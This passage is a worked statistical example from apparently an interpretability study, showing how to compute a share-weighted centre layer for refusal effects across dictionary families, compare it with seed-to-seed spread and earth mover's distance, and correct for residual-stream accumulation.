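
### A worked example

Suppose the researchers measure effects at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, subtract the random baseline, and divide by the total. Each layer ℓ then has a share s(ℓ), and the centre of the effect is

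c = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ).

Suppose dictionaries from family A give shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20. The centre, or average layer weighted by share, is 0.8 + 2.4 + 8 + 4 = 15.2. If family B gives shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at the same layers, the centre is 3.2 + 4.8 + 1.6 + 2 = 11.6. A team using family A would therefore place refusal 3.6 layers later than a team using family B.

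Whether that gap matters depends on how much the centre moves when only the seed changes. Here are two possible outcomes with three seeds per family:

| Spread between seeds | Centres in family A | Centres in family B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 14.9, 15.2, 15.5 | 11.3, 11.6, 11.9 |
| Large | 12.0, 15.2, 18.4 | 8.4, 11.6, 14.8 |

The averages are the same in both rows. In the first, every seed in family A gives a later centre than every seed in family B, so the choice of family clearly moves the location. In the second, two seeds from the same family can differ by 6.4 layers, much more than the 3.6 layers between the family averages. That gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A researcher with one dictionary from each family would see the same 3.6-layer gap in either case and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

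Two profiles can also differ but have the same centre. An effect split evenly between layers 8 and 20 has a centre of 14, and so does one split evenly between layers 12 and 16. A better measure is the average distance the effect has to move to turn one profile into the other (the earth mover's distance). It is 4 layers for these two profiles and 3.6 for families A and B. The researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, along with a rule such as "the location is stable if changing the family moves the profile no further than changing the seed does".

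Comparisons between sites must also correct for the way the residual stream accumulates what each layer writes. Suppose family A's shares describe what the four layers write, and no other layer writes anything relevant. The signal in the residual stream is then the running sum, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. If the effects there are proportional to this signal, dividing each value by their total of 2.2 gives shares centred at about layer 16.9, compared with 15.2 at the write sites. Accumulation alone would therefore produce a difference of 1.7 layers, and the sites would disagree only if the measured difference departed from that.

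If the computation is spread out, the profile should be broad in every family, including the undecomposed baseline. A narrow profile would support the localists if it stayed in the same place after this correction, but not if it moved further between families or sites than between seeds.

The same formula, applied to Khindkar and Povarova's compliance scores, gives a centre at layer 24.7 for the harm-related features and layer 17.8 for the self-reference features. Neither centre is near a layer with a dictionary. If the true harm effects at layers 20 and 31 were at opposite ends of their intervals, the harm-related centre could be anywhere from about 20.6 to 28.6, and that range doesn't include variation between seeds.
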